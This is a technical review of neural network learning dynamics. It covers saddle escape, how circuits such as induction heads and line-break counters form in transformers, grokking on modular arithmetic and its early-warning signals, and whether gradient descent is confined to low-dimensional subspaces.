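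In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) calculated how long the first plateau lasts in deeper networks. If r layers start with weights of a small size ε and the rest start with weights of ordinary size, the plateau's length is proportional to ln(1/ε) when r is 2 and to 1/ε^(r−2) when r is 3 or more. Cutting ε from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the plateau 1.5 times as long with two small layers, 10 times as long with three and 100 times as long with four. In a network with a single output, several features leave the first saddle together, so networks do not always learn patterns one at a time. The result requires some correlation between the target and the individual inputs, which not every task has.

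### A transformer that learns to break lines

A language model that breaks lines at a fixed width has to track how many characters the current line contains. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku represents this count as a position along a curve in its activations. Such a curve is a one-dimensional manifold because one number is enough to locate a point on it, even though it bends through several dimensions. Attention heads then transform the curve to estimate how much room is left on the line.

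In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Chaudhari tracked how such a curve formed in a small transformer trained on synthetic text. The curve emerged as the model began to predict line breaks accurately. Early in training, ablating the subspace for the character count had no effect. As the curve formed and settled into its final shape, the same ablation raised the loss more and more and suppressed line-break predictions. The early null result is consistent with the subspace not yet holding a count, but it does not rule out earlier preparation elsewhere in the network.

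The weights showed signs of escaping a saddle. Updates to the attention matrices had low rank, as they do in a linear network when one pattern outgrows the rest. The loss surface also had negative curvature for a time, meaning that it bent downwards along some direction. In the two-layer example, the curvature along the direction in which both weights grow together is 3u − s, so it is negative at first and turns positive once the pattern's strength u passes a third of its final value s. As in that example, smaller starting weights delayed the transition.

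Small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks provide more direct evidence of useful progress during a plateau. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) found that these models often develop a partial solution during the plateau, while their outputs become repetitive and their internal vectors for different tokens become nearly parallel. Attention can shift gradually towards the right pattern before the loss drops. When Gopalani and Hu biased attention towards or away from that pattern during training, the length of the plateau changed, so the shift in attention affected when the loss dropped.

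### Why a parity task seems to offer no partial credit

Some tasks appear to rule out gradual progress. In a sparse parity task, the input is a list of n random bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. Suppose the label is the product of bits 3, 8 and 20. A rule that multiplies only bits 3 and 8 is right exactly half the time, the same as guessing, because the missing bit flips the answer at random. Its accuracy doesn't show that two of the three bits are correct. With 50 bits there are 19,600 possible sets of three, and it seems a network could only try them blindly.

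Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, showed that networks do better than blind search. In a million training runs on a small version of the task, none succeeded unusually early, whereas a blind search would sometimes succeed immediately by luck. The time to success depended mostly on the starting weights and much less on the random order of the data. Widening the network also brought diminishing returns, whereas extra width would speed up a blind search by allowing more guesses in parallel.

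Gradual progress is possible because a neuron starts with every bit as input and does not have to select a subset first. For example, if the label is the product of two out of five bits and a single neuron's weights all equal one, the formula that Barak and colleagues derived gives an average gradient step that raises the two relevant weights by 3/16 of the learning rate and lowers the other three by 1/16. The neuron cannot compute the parity by itself, but its gradient already separates the relevant bits from the irrelevant ones. This difference shrinks roughly as n^(−(k−1)/2), where n is the number of bits and k is the number of relevant ones. For longer inputs it therefore takes many examples to detect, and the loss shows no change for most of training.

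Barak and colleagues also proved that such a plateau occurs in an idealised network that multiplies k weighted sums together. For k of at least 3 and long inputs, the network spends nearly all its training time with an error of at least 49%. As in the linear network, this happens because each relevant weight grows at a rate proportional to the product of the others. The largest distance that any weight has moved from its starting value reveals progress that the error does not show. It grows steadily during the plateau and distinguishes this run from one trained on random labels.

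### Formation as a rare event

Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, draws the opposite conclusion from tasks of this kind. On this view, the slow step in forming a circuit is a chance event in which all the missing parts align at once, and alignment of all but one earns nothing. The rate of formation, J, resembles the rate at which crystals start to form in a cooling liquid:

J = N × ν × σ(c) × e^(−βK) − D

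N is the number of free sites, such as attention heads that do not yet have another function, and ν is how often an attempt occurs. The drive σ(c) depends on the share c of the training data on which the ability helps. K is the number of parts that still have to align, and each one divides the chance that an attempt succeeds by e^β. D is the rate at which circuits fall apart. The exponential comes from multiplying probabilities. If each part is in place in one attempt out of ten, three independent parts are all in place in one attempt out of a thousand, and β is ln 10, or about 2.3.

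Dong found that induction never formed in 12 runs of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model when repeated passages made up 26% or less of the training mix, but it formed in 4 of 5 runs at 28%. In a smaller artificial task, fully formed circuits survived in all 8 runs when 2% of the data still exercised them. When none of the data did, their performance fell to chance within 200 steps.

To test the dependence on K, Dong trained models in stages so that they already had some of a circuit's parts, then measured how long the remaining parts took to form. With three parts missing, the median wait was 4,550 steps for a three-part circuit, 6,225 for a four-part circuit and 5,412 for a five-part circuit. The wait seems to depend on the missing parts rather than on the circuit's total size, although the estimates are so uncertain that the true medians could differ considerably. Steady amplification would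 probably give the same pattern, because parts already in place would not need to grow again.

The distribution of waiting times separates the two explanations better. If formation is a rare accident, waiting times should be memoryless, as in radioactive decay. A run that has gone 10,000 steps without forming the circuit would be no closer to forming it than one that has just begun. In Dong's easiest setting, arrival times varied by only about 7% across 60 runs, but in the two hardest settings the waiting times were close to memoryless. Dong designed those two settings to require three parts, then discovered that the models had found a two-part shortcut and withdrew the estimate, based on those settings, of how much training time each part adds. The waiting times still show that chance can dominate when formation is difficult.

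Dong proves that partial alignment gives no benefit for any feature that reads only some of the relevant bits. The proof does not apply to the neuron in the five-bit example, because that neuron reads every bit. A parity task can therefore give no benefit for a partial answer and still provide a gradient towards the full one. Dong suggests that batch size determines which process dominates. Large batches make the small gradient difference detectable, so growth is steady, while in small batches noise obscures it and chance determines the timing.

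The comparison with crystals also rests on an unproved assumption, as Dong acknowledges. Before the circuit forms, the parameters must move through the surrounding region of parameter space fast enough that their earlier history stops mattering, which is called mixing. The standard theory of rare escapes from a stable region guarantees an exponential rate and memoryless waiting times only if mixing occurs. Nobody has proved that it does for transformers trained by stochastic gradient descent. Memoryless waiting times are consistent with mixing but do not prove it. For parity tasks, theorems about how much computation such problems require separately support the claim that the training needed grows exponentially with the number of parts.

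### Tests on language models

Dong tested for the all-or-nothing property in three Pythia models, from 70 to 410 million parameters, soon after their circuits had formed. The tests covered seven abilities, including copying, counting and subject–verb agreement. In 32 of more than a hundred combinations of model, checkpoint and ability, the ability was present and at least two heads were individually necessary. Ablating one of these heads left a median of 17% of the ability, while ablating a random other head left all of it. If the necessary heads had contributed equally, 50% to 83% would have remained, depending on how many there were. All 32 results fell below the expected figure, and 22 also met a stricter criterion, set in advance, that no more than 25% remain.

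This result is weaker evidence for chance alignment than it appears. Dong counted a head as part of the circuit only if removing it destroyed the ability, so the selection favours heads whose removal causes a large loss of ability. More importantly, the result describes a finished circuit, not how it formed. In the two-layer linear network, setting either a or b to zero removes the whole output, even though the pattern grew smoothly from the start. The temporary negative curvature in the line-breaking model would not settle the question either, because a chance escape from a stable region usually crosses a saddle too.

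Forecasts of arrival time are more informative. Induction relies on a head in an earlier layer that attends to the previous token, and this head forms first. In five Pythia models, Dong found that the induction head took 1.24 times as long to form as the previous-token head. Forecasts for six other Pythia models using the same ratio had a median error of 5%, and none was off by more than 25%. But Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, found that five Pythia models all acquired induction at the same checkpoint, after about 2.1 billion tokens, so predicting that point for every model might have been nearly as accurate.

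Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seed. The models learned to copy repeated text between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Those whose previous-token head formed earlier also learned to copy earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.98, and the head formed a median of 975 steps before copying. A rule based on the training loss predicted the order equally well, but only a median of 50 steps in advance.

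These results are hard to reconcile with a memoryless final step. Howe used half of the runs to set a forecast window about 300 steps wide, centred 975 steps after the previous-token head formed, and copying appeared within that window in all 15 of the other runs. If the remaining wait had been memoryless with a median of 975 steps, only about one run in nine would have landed there. The last stage in these models looks like steady growth, but this does not refute Dong's theory, which allows for predictable timing when the barrier is low.

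Dong's experiments on delay concern the number of free sites. A 70-million-parameter Pythia model that had not yet acquired induction trained on ordinary text for some time before repeated passages were added. With no delay, induction formed in 506 steps on average. After a delay of 600 steps it took 1,108, and after 1,200 steps 1,115. After 3,600 steps it did not form in a further 4,400 steps. Meanwhile the validation loss (the loss on text held back from training) kept falling smoothly, so ordinary monitoring would not have revealed the problem.

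During the delay, each head's attention became more concentrated. Resetting only the query and key weights, which determine where heads attend, restored the ability to learn induction in 6 of 6 runs. Resetting the value and output weights, which determine what heads copy, restored it in none. This suggests that the heads had settled into other attention patterns. A training mix with at least 72% repeated passages also revived learning in both runs that used it. The deadline was later in larger models, at more than 8,000 steps for 410 million parameters and about 3,200 for 70 million.

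Commitment of this kind could block either form of assembly. It leaves fewer heads available to align by chance, and a head whose attention is already concentrated receives only a weak gradient towards a different pattern. The delay experiments therefore support Dong's account of how learning becomes blocked more than they support the claim that parts align simultaneously.

### When partial progress is rewarded

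Whether part of a circuit is useful by itself depends on the data. Howe's artificial language combined simple rules for which token followed which with repeated passages. When Howe removed the repetition, the previous-token head did not form in any of the 10 runs, because predicting the next token from the rules required only the current token. With repetition, the head formed well before copying did. This suggests that the head was already useful to a weak, unfinished induction circuit, much as a small weight in one layer of the linear network is useful to the other layer.

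Language seems to offer much more partial credit than parity does. In Dong's parity experiments, one additional part made the wait at least 11 times longer, while the Pythia forecasts imply a factor of only about 1.26. Dong explains the difference by saying that real circuits assemble in stages, with the independently useful parts first, and that only a small final step requires joint alignment. On this account, the two views differ mainly about that last step.

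The two accounts still make different predictions about early signals. If a circuit grows steadily, some internal quantity, such as the movement of weights or attention, should rise during the plateau and predict when an individual run will succeed. If the last step is a rare accident, no such quantity can predict when it will happen. A researcher could at best estimate its rate from the free heads and the training mix, and use that to forecast the average timing over many runs. Early signs of the circuit's parts would then show that the circuit could form, but not that it was about to.

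A part can also form for reasons unrelated to the circuit. In a second language, Howe made the next token depend partly on the previous one, so the previous-token head was useful even without induction. The head then formed in all 10 runs in which the training data or the architecture prevented induction, and an alarm based on it alone was wrong every time. An alarm that also required early signs of copying was never triggered in these runs, and it still gave a median warning of 1,900 steps where induction could form.

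## Whether structure forms before a network generalises

Modular addition is the best-studied test of whether a circuit forms before performance improves, because researchers know which algorithm the network ends up using. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. With p = 7, 5 + 4 gives 2. Small transformers usually fit their training pairs thousands of steps before they can answer new ones, a pattern called grokking.

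In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the algorithm a network had learned and concluded that it forms well before the network generalises. Studies from 2026 have measured other kinds of structure in similar networks, and their results seem to conflict on whether structure forms before generalisation.

### Adding numbers as angles

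The network places each number on a circle. At frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/p, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. With p = 7 and k = 1, each unit is a turn of 51.4°, so 5 becomes 257.1° and 4 becomes 205.7°. The angles add up to 462.9°. A full turn doesn't change the direction, so this is equivalent to 102.9°, the angle for 2, which is the remainder when 9 is divided by 7.

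Since the network has only cosines and sines to work with, it adds the angles using standard identities. Write w for 2πk/p:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

In the example, the first line is (−0.223)(−0.901) − (−0.975)(−0.434) = −0.22, the cosine of 102.9°. The attention and MLP layers compute these products. A neuron cannot multiply two inputs directly, but a nonlinear function of their sum can include their product, since (x + y)² contains the term 2xy.

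The output layer then gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. The network adds up the scores from several frequencies:

| Candidate answer | 2 (correct) | 1 or 3 | 0 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at k = 1 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| Score at k = 2 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 |
| Total | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 |

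With one frequency, the correct answer leads by 0.38. With two it leads by 1.60, because the wrong answers that score high at one frequency score low at the other. A second frequency matters more when p is larger. When p is 113, the best wrong answer at any single frequency scores 0.998.

Nanda and colleagues found this algorithm, using five frequencies, in a one-layer transformer trained on 30% of all pairs with p = 113. The weights that turn neuron activations into output scores acted along about ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. When the researchers kept only those ten directions of the activations, the loss halved. When they removed only those directions, it rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing. The circuit therefore uses few directions, in both the activations and this weight matrix, but many neurons, since 433 of the 512 respond mainly at one of the five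 frequencies. The number of frequencies depends partly on the learning rule. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks trained by ordinary backpropagation needed 6.7 frequencies on average to recover 95% of their test accuracy, and networks trained with another rule needed 9.3.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Once researchers know the key frequencies, they can measure how much an earlier checkpoint relies on them. Nanda and colleagues used a Fourier transform to write the output scores as a sum of waves over all pairs (a, b). They then defined two measures:

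- **Restricted loss** is the loss when the output keeps only a constant and the waves cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) at the five key frequencies. It falls as the circuit becomes able to answer without help.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs when the output loses those waves and keeps everything else. It is low while the network relies on memorised answers, which spread over many frequencies, and rises as the network comes to rely on the circuit.

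These measures divide the training run into three phases. An epoch is a single step here, because every update uses the whole training set.

| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Ordinary loss | Total squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | stays high | falls | training loss falls, test loss stays high | |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | starts to fall | rises | both stay flat | fall smoothly |
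| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | test loss drops suddenly | fall sharply |

The network starts to rely on the circuit while its test loss is still flat. The loss probably stays flat because memorised answers interfere on new pairs. Suppose the circuit puts the right answer ahead by 2 on an unseen pair, but the memorising weights favour a wrong answer by 5. The network gets the pair wrong, although the circuit alone would get it right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same condition, with test accuracy staying low until the periodic features exist and reach the output with enough margin. The memorising weights shrink during cleanup, which Nanda and colleagues attribute to weight decay.

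Nanda and colleagues calculated restricted loss using key frequencies taken from the finished network, so nobody could have calculated it during training to forecast generalisation. They also had no way to predict when cleanup would begin. Like any search that starts from the final circuit, restricted loss is biased towards structure that survived training.

### Other group operations

The same sequence appears in tasks where order matters. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to combine permutations, the ways of rearranging a set of objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, and doing one and then another gives a third. The network represents each permutation as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and scores each candidate answer by how closely its matrix matches the product. The algorithm for modular addition is the special case in which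 the matrices are rotations.

Chughtai and colleagues found this algorithm in every network they examined, across seven groups of operations and two architectures. For permutations of five objects, restricted and excluded loss again showed phases of memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup, although these partly overlapped. Test accuracy rose only after restricted loss had begun to fall.

Their main network also shows that a structure that forms early may contribute little to the network's performance. The network learned two kinds of matrix. The first, learned around epoch 250, is a single number, +1 or −1, that records whether a permutation is even or odd. The second, learned by about epoch 50,000, is a 4 × 4 matrix that identifies the permutation completely. Removing the first from the final output raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 0.0006, while removing the second raised it to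 7.23. Knowing whether the answer is even or odd only narrows 120 candidates to 60. Across 50 seeds, the networks also differed in which matrices they learned and how many, so a researcher watching a new run would not know in advance which structure to track.

When structure appears to form also depends on the coordinates used to measure it. Multiplication modulo a prime becomes addition if each nonzero number is written as a power of a suitable base and relabelled by its exponent. Modulo 7 with base 3, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, which leaves remainder 1. This relabelling makes it easy to find periodic structure that is easy to miss in the original order of the numbers. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026) measured when structure appeared in 60 networks. For multiplication, it appeared before generalisation at two of the three primes when measured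 in the task's own coordinates. The paper replaces an earlier version that called one such signal a causal precursor of grokking.

### Three objects that researchers measured in 2026

Restricted loss requires knowledge of the algorithm. Three studies from 2026 used measures that do not, and each examined a different object. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measured activations. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, measured weight matrices. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measured the curvature of the loss surface. They also used different definitions of generalisation:

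| Study | Object | Date of the signal | Date of generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | spread of the last hidden layer's activations on 512 training pairs | first fall of more than 0.05 in normalised entropy within about 1,000 steps | 99% test accuracy |
| Mehendale and Chopra | singular values of the weights that feed the MLP | steepest fall in effective rank after step 4,000 | 95% test accuracy |
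| Xu | effect of swapping the order of two updates | first value above 20 and above ten times the starting level | 98% test accuracy at three evaluations in a row |

### Entropy of the activations

Truong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition with p = 97. They calculated the covariance matrix of the last hidden layer's activations, turned its eigenvalues into shares q that add up to one, and computed

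H̃ = −Σ q log q / log d

where d is the number of dimensions. H̃ is 1 if the activations spread equally in all directions and 0 if they lie on a line. On average it fell from about 0.78 to 0.609 by the time test accuracy reached 99%, at step 14,360. With 128 dimensions, this is a fall from the equivalent of 44 equally strong directions to 19.

The entropy drop used to date the signal came before generalisation in all ten seeds, by an average of 1,020 steps. But test accuracy starts rising well before it reaches 99%. In Mehendale and Chopra's similar transformers, accuracy was already about 60% some 750 to 950 steps before it reached 95%. The entropy signal may therefore coincide with the rise in accuracy rather than precede it. Entropy also declines throughout the plateau, but only by an average of about 0.012 per 1,000 steps, and the criterion detects a much steeper decline.

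Truong and colleagues also present 0.609 as a critical threshold that entropy crosses before the network generalises, but this is the average entropy at the moment of generalisation, across seeds that ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. In the seed with the highest value, entropy was still above the threshold when test accuracy reached 99%. Their forecasts of the time remaining are off by about 4% at the last step before generalisation, but the 95% interval for a single run is roughly 6,000 steps either way.

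To test for causation, Truong and colleagues mixed 10% of another example's activations into each example's own during training. This delayed generalisation by about 5,000 steps, though all ten networks still generalised. The delay was about 8,300 steps when they also held the overall size of the weights to its normal course. The test probably does not isolate the effect of entropy. If the other example is chosen at random, mixing multiplies the covariance matrix by about 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, which leaves the shares q unchanged. Any effect on entropy must therefore come from how the network trains on the mixed activations, and mixing could delay learning in other ways. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rule out such side effects.

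Low entropy is not sufficient for generalisation. An MLP trained on a smaller version of the task memorised its training pairs and its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, yet its test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. Its activations never lined up with the Fourier waves. The early drop was also less reliable on permutations of five objects, where it came before generalisation in five of ten seeds. Those networks generalised within a few thousand steps, which left little time to detect a drop using a 1,000-step window.

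### Rank of the weight matrices

Mehendale and Chopra measured effective rank as the exponential of the entropy of a matrix's normalised singular values. Their transformers also learned addition modulo 97, and 29 seeds generalised. All 29 had memorised the training pairs by step 250 but reached 95% test accuracy between steps 6,500 and 21,000. Because this timing varied so much, they could tell whether a fall in rank follows memorisation or generalisation.

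Effective rank fell twice. Weight decay caused the first fall by shrinking the random starting weights to 2% of their size by step 4,000. The second fall was steepest an average of 905 steps after test accuracy reached 95%, and the times of these two events had a correlation of 0.99 across the 29 seeds. Fifteen of the seeds were a replication, trained only after the researchers had settled on the timing measure, and they gave nearly the same lag. The second fall started about 1,900 steps before its steepest point, but test accuracy had already passed 10% when it started in 28 of the seeds.

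Seven other transformers memorised the training pairs and never generalised. Their effective rank fell by 15–23% after step 4,000, compared with 60% in the networks that generalised. Six of the seven had weaker weight decay, which makes them an imperfect comparison, but the seventh had the same settings as the networks that generalised, and its rank fell by only 15%.

### Why accuracy can exaggerate compression

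A common way to count the directions a network needs is to delete the weakest singular directions of a weight matrix until test accuracy drops. The result depends on the margin, the gap between the score of the correct answer and that of the best wrong one. If the correct answer scores 0.35 and the best wrong answer 0.25, deleting a direction that shifts the gap by 0.20 in favour of the wrong answer changes the prediction, so the direction counts as necessary. Later in training, the scores might be 0.60 and 0.13. Deleting the same direction would then shift the gap by the same amount without changing the prediction, so the direction would no longer count as necessary.

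Mehendale and Chopra found this in an MLP with 128 hidden neurons. Between steps 12,500 and 20,000, the number of first-layer directions needed to keep 99% of test accuracy fell from 109 to 65. The median margin grew from 0.105 to 0.470 during this apparent compression, so they also counted the directions needed to keep the output scores within 10% of their original values. That count was about 122 both before the network generalised and at step 20,000.

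By the end of training, the accuracy-based count had risen again to 89, while effective rank had fallen from 114 to 104. A researcher could have reported that the network was expanding or compressing, depending on which measure they used.

In the transformers, by contrast, the compression was real. Preserving the outputs required between 27 and 53 directions per matrix 3,000 steps before the 95% mark, but only between 11 and 17 at that mark. Mehendale and Chopra attribute the difference mainly to architecture. The transformer's embedding confines the input to about four frequencies before it reaches the MLP layer, whereas the standalone MLP spreads its first-layer weights over most of the 48 available frequencies.

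### Curvature of the loss surface

Xu's signal, the commutator defect, compares two updates made in opposite orders. Starting from the same parameters, Xu updates the network on batch A and then batch B, and separately on B and then A. The defect is the distance between the end points divided by the product of the two step lengths:

D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ ‖ηg_B‖)

Here g_A and g_B are the gradients on the two batches at the starting point. For example, a network might have one parameter, θ = 1, a step size of 0.1, and losses of ½θ² on A and −θ on B. Updating on A and then B moves θ to 0.9 and then 1.0, while updating on B and then A moves it to 1.1 and then 0.99. The end points differ by 0.01, and dividing this by the product of the two initial step lengths, 0.1 × 0.1, gives a defect of 1. If both losses were straight lines, the order would not matter and the defect would be zero. A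 high defect therefore indicates curvature, but it does not identify a circuit or count directions.

In Xu's earlier experiments on modular arithmetic, the defect rose 600 to 1,600 steps before generalisation. The newer study adds two tasks: SCAN, in which a transformer translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and Dyck, in which it tracks how deeply brackets are nested. On SCAN, the defect rose first in 11 of the 12 runs that generalised, and Xu detected no onset in the other. On Dyck, it rose first in all 15 runs according to the per-run results, but in 14 according to the text elsewhere in the study.

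The signal appears early, but it gives little indication of when a given run will generalise. In three Dyck runs with the same learning rate, the defect crossed its threshold at step 200, and the networks generalised at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. Xu also reports that the lead time grows in close proportion to the time to generalisation. This follows largely from how lead time is defined, as the time to generalisation minus an onset that is usually very early.

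The controls don't establish whether the signal is specific to networks that generalise. Xu reports no false positives among six SCAN and Dyck networks trained without weight decay, but the only evidence given is that none of them generalised, which doesn't show that the defect stayed low. In the earlier modular arithmetic experiments, curvature grew 30- to 50-fold even in networks that never generalised. This far exceeds the tenfold criterion, so only the second requirement, a value above 20, could have prevented a false positive.

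In Xu's experiments, a single push designed to increase the defect cut the time to generalisation on Dyck from about 2,900 steps to 1,500, had no effect on modular arithmetic, and stopped the SCAN network from generalising within its training budget. Xu also removed the part of each update that lay outside the directions of earlier learning, which prevented generalisation on modular arithmetic and delayed it on Dyck and SCAN. But this also removes most of the ways the network could learn something new, so the result does not show that curvature itself is necessary.

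The same study supports Mehendale and Chopra's timing. On SCAN and Dyck, one singular value of the attention weights eventually grew much larger than the rest, but most of this gap opened after the networks had generalised.

### A Fourier signal that also rises without generalisation

The clearest reason for caution about early signals comes from a measure of how periodic the weights are. Mehendale and Chopra took the Fourier transform of each neuron's input weights, scaled it to length one, summed the fourth powers of its entries, and averaged the results over neurons. For the transformer, they used the embedding's dimensions in place of neurons. A pure cosine scores 0.5, and random weights score about 0.02 to 0.03. They set the alarm threshold at three standard deviations above the average of an early baseline period.

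With a baseline of 2,500 steps, the alarm went off before generalisation in all 14 transformers that generalised, with a median lead of 7,625 steps. It also went off in all seven transformers that never generalised. In the standalone MLPs, it went off in all 15 that learned addition and in all five trained on random labels, where there was no rule to find. Its timing depended heavily on the baseline, and extending this to 5,000 steps cut the transformers' median lead to 5,250 steps.

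Periodic weights do not guarantee the rest of the algorithm, perhaps because they are only its first step. A neuron that computes cos(wa) + cos(wb) is periodic in both inputs but carries no information about their sum. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) measures how much a neuron's activation depends on the sum by averaging the activation over all pairs with the same sum and calculating the share of its total variation that remains. For this neuron the share is zero. Squaring its output produces a term cos(w(a+b)), along with others that the algorithm does not need, and raises the share to 40%.

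### The order of events in the same networks

Because the three studies date generalisation differently, their lead times cannot be combined into one sequence. Mehendale and Chopra's transformers provide a better comparison, since the researchers also calculated restricted and excluded loss for the same 29 seeds:

| Event | Average time relative to 95% test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Restricted loss half-way down | 1,966 steps before |
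| Second fall in effective rank begins | 1,888 steps before |
| Excluded loss half-way up | 1,026 steps before |
| Directions needed for the outputs half-way down (three of four matrices) | 741 to 957 steps before |
| Steepest fall in effective rank | 905 steps after |

The half-way points refer to a window that opens 3,000 steps before the 95% mark. At that time restricted loss averaged 2.09, well below the 4.6 expected from guessing, while test accuracy was only 16%. The Fourier circuit had therefore formed to a useful degree before the network could answer most new pairs, as Nanda and colleagues found. But the phases overlapped more than in their main network. By the time excluded loss had risen half-way, the network already answered more than half of the new pairs correctly.

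The outputs narrowed as accuracy rose, but most of the second fall in effective rank came after the 95% mark. This difference in timing explains much of the apparent disagreement between the 2026 studies. The entropy of the activations falls as they align with the Fourier waves, and this alignment starts during the plateau. The rank of a weight matrix also reflects leftover memorising weights, which take longer to disappear.

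### Whether either kind of structure causes generalisation

If low rank caused generalisation, imposing it from the start should help. Mehendale and Chopra tested this by writing a weight matrix as a product AB, whose inner dimension r limits the rank. Because factorising a matrix itself changes training, they compared each limit with a control in which r was too large to restrict the rank. In the standalone MLP, factorising made generalisation seven to eight times faster even at full rank, so without the control, low rank would have appeared to speed up learning.

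For the transformer weights that feed the MLP layer, the results were:

| Limit on rank | Seeds that generalised | Average step of 95% test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 128 (control) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 |
| 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 |
| 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 |
| 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 |

The finished circuit needs only about 13 directions of this matrix, so the first three limits leave enough room for it, but none of them made the network generalise sooner. Limiting the embedding was worse, preventing generalisation in 15 of 20 runs, although the five that succeeded were slightly faster than the control. A network may need spare directions to learn a circuit that later uses only a few. These experiments do not test the separate claim that removing memorised answers late in training helps.

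Nor is low rank necessary. The standalone MLP reached 100% test accuracy while its outputs still depended on about 122 of 128 first-layer directions.

The case for the Fourier circuit is stronger, because removing it from a finished network destroys its ability to add. This shows that generalisation depends on the circuit, but not that supplying periodic structure early would make the network generalise sooner. One training recipe that starts with Fourier features speeds up grokking on modular tasks, but it also normalises the residual stream and the output layer, enlarges the output scores and drops weight decay. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) separated these ingredients in 960 runs and found that the speed-up depends on how they interact. The experiments so far support a causal role for the completed circuit once its scores outweigh the memorised ones, while low-rank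 weights look mostly like a consequence of generalisation.

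## Low-dimensional paths through parameter space

Several studies since 2018 have reported that a network's path through parameter space soon settles into a few directions. If so, a researcher could follow a circuit's formation by tracking a few numbers instead of millions. However, the studies selected the directions in different ways, and their results depend heavily on that choice.

### Gradients and curvature

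The oldest version of the claim distinguishes directions by curvature, the rate at which the slope of the loss changes. The eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue gives the curvature along one of them. In a network that sorts images into k classes, about k eigenvalues are usually much larger than the rest. Their eigenvectors span the dominant subspace, and the bulk subspace contains every direction perpendicular to it.

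Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, measured the share of the gradient g that lies in the dominant subspace:

share = ‖g_dominant‖² / ‖g‖²

In several kinds of network trained to classify handwritten digits or small photographs, the share of the gradient in the dominant subspace began small and rose to nearly 1 early in training. The subspace changed little after about 100 steps. Gur-Ari and colleagues inferred that learning might happen mostly within it, since a step along the dominant part of the gradient should lower the loss almost as much as a step along the full gradient. But the gradient also concentrated in networks trained on random labels, so concentration alone doesn't show that a network has found a general rule.

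### Small subnetworks that can train alone

A second line of work looked for early commitment in individual weights. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018) introduced a procedure of training a network, deleting some of its weights, resetting the others to their starting values and repeating. In small networks, the sparse subnetwork that remained could often train to full accuracy by itself. In deeper networks, the remaining weights had to be reset to values from later in training. *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) reports subnetworks 50–99% smaller than the original that trained successfully from weights saved 0.1–7% of the way through training.

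Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, studied this early period in ResNet-20, an image classifier. In each round they deleted the smallest 20% of the remaining weights, leaving 16.8% after eight rounds. That subnetwork matched the full network if they reset it to its weights from step 500 or later, though resetting to later than step 2,000 brought almost no further benefit. The full network's accuracy was only approaching 80% at step 2,000 and reached 91.5% by the end of training.

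Shuffling the weights within each layer removed the benefit of those first steps, so the useful change was specific to individual weights. Labels were not strictly necessary. Pretraining the network to recognise how an image had been rotated produced a similar benefit, although it took about 32 times as long. Pretraining on random labels produced no benefit.

These results do not show that training uses few directions. ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, so the subnetwork still had about 45,000 that could move independently. Frankle and colleagues also chose which weights to keep by looking at fully trained networks. A trainable subnetwork therefore existed by step 500, but ordinary training may not have relied on it.

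### Training with and without the dominant directions

In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested the 2018 inference directly. They trained three small networks normally until the dominant part of the gradient was about 95% as long as the whole gradient. They then continued training three copies of each network, one with ordinary steps, one with only the dominant part of each step, and one with only the bulk part, recalculating the dominant subspace at every step.

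The loss stopped falling and eventually rose slowly when training used only the dominant steps. With only the bulk steps, it fell as fast as in ordinary training, even though the researchers had discarded most of each step. The networks still had much to learn at the switch, when training accuracy was about 53% for the photograph classifier and about 69% for a transformer that judged the sentiment of film reviews. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) reports the same pattern for training spread over several workers that periodically average their weights.

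The dominant part still has some uses. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, Zakarin and Singh (2025) switched a network to dominant steps at step 30, and it kept learning until about step 50. They also trained networks on bulk steps from the start. These networks often did as well as ordinary ones, but at larger learning rates they frequently diverged because the curvature kept rising.

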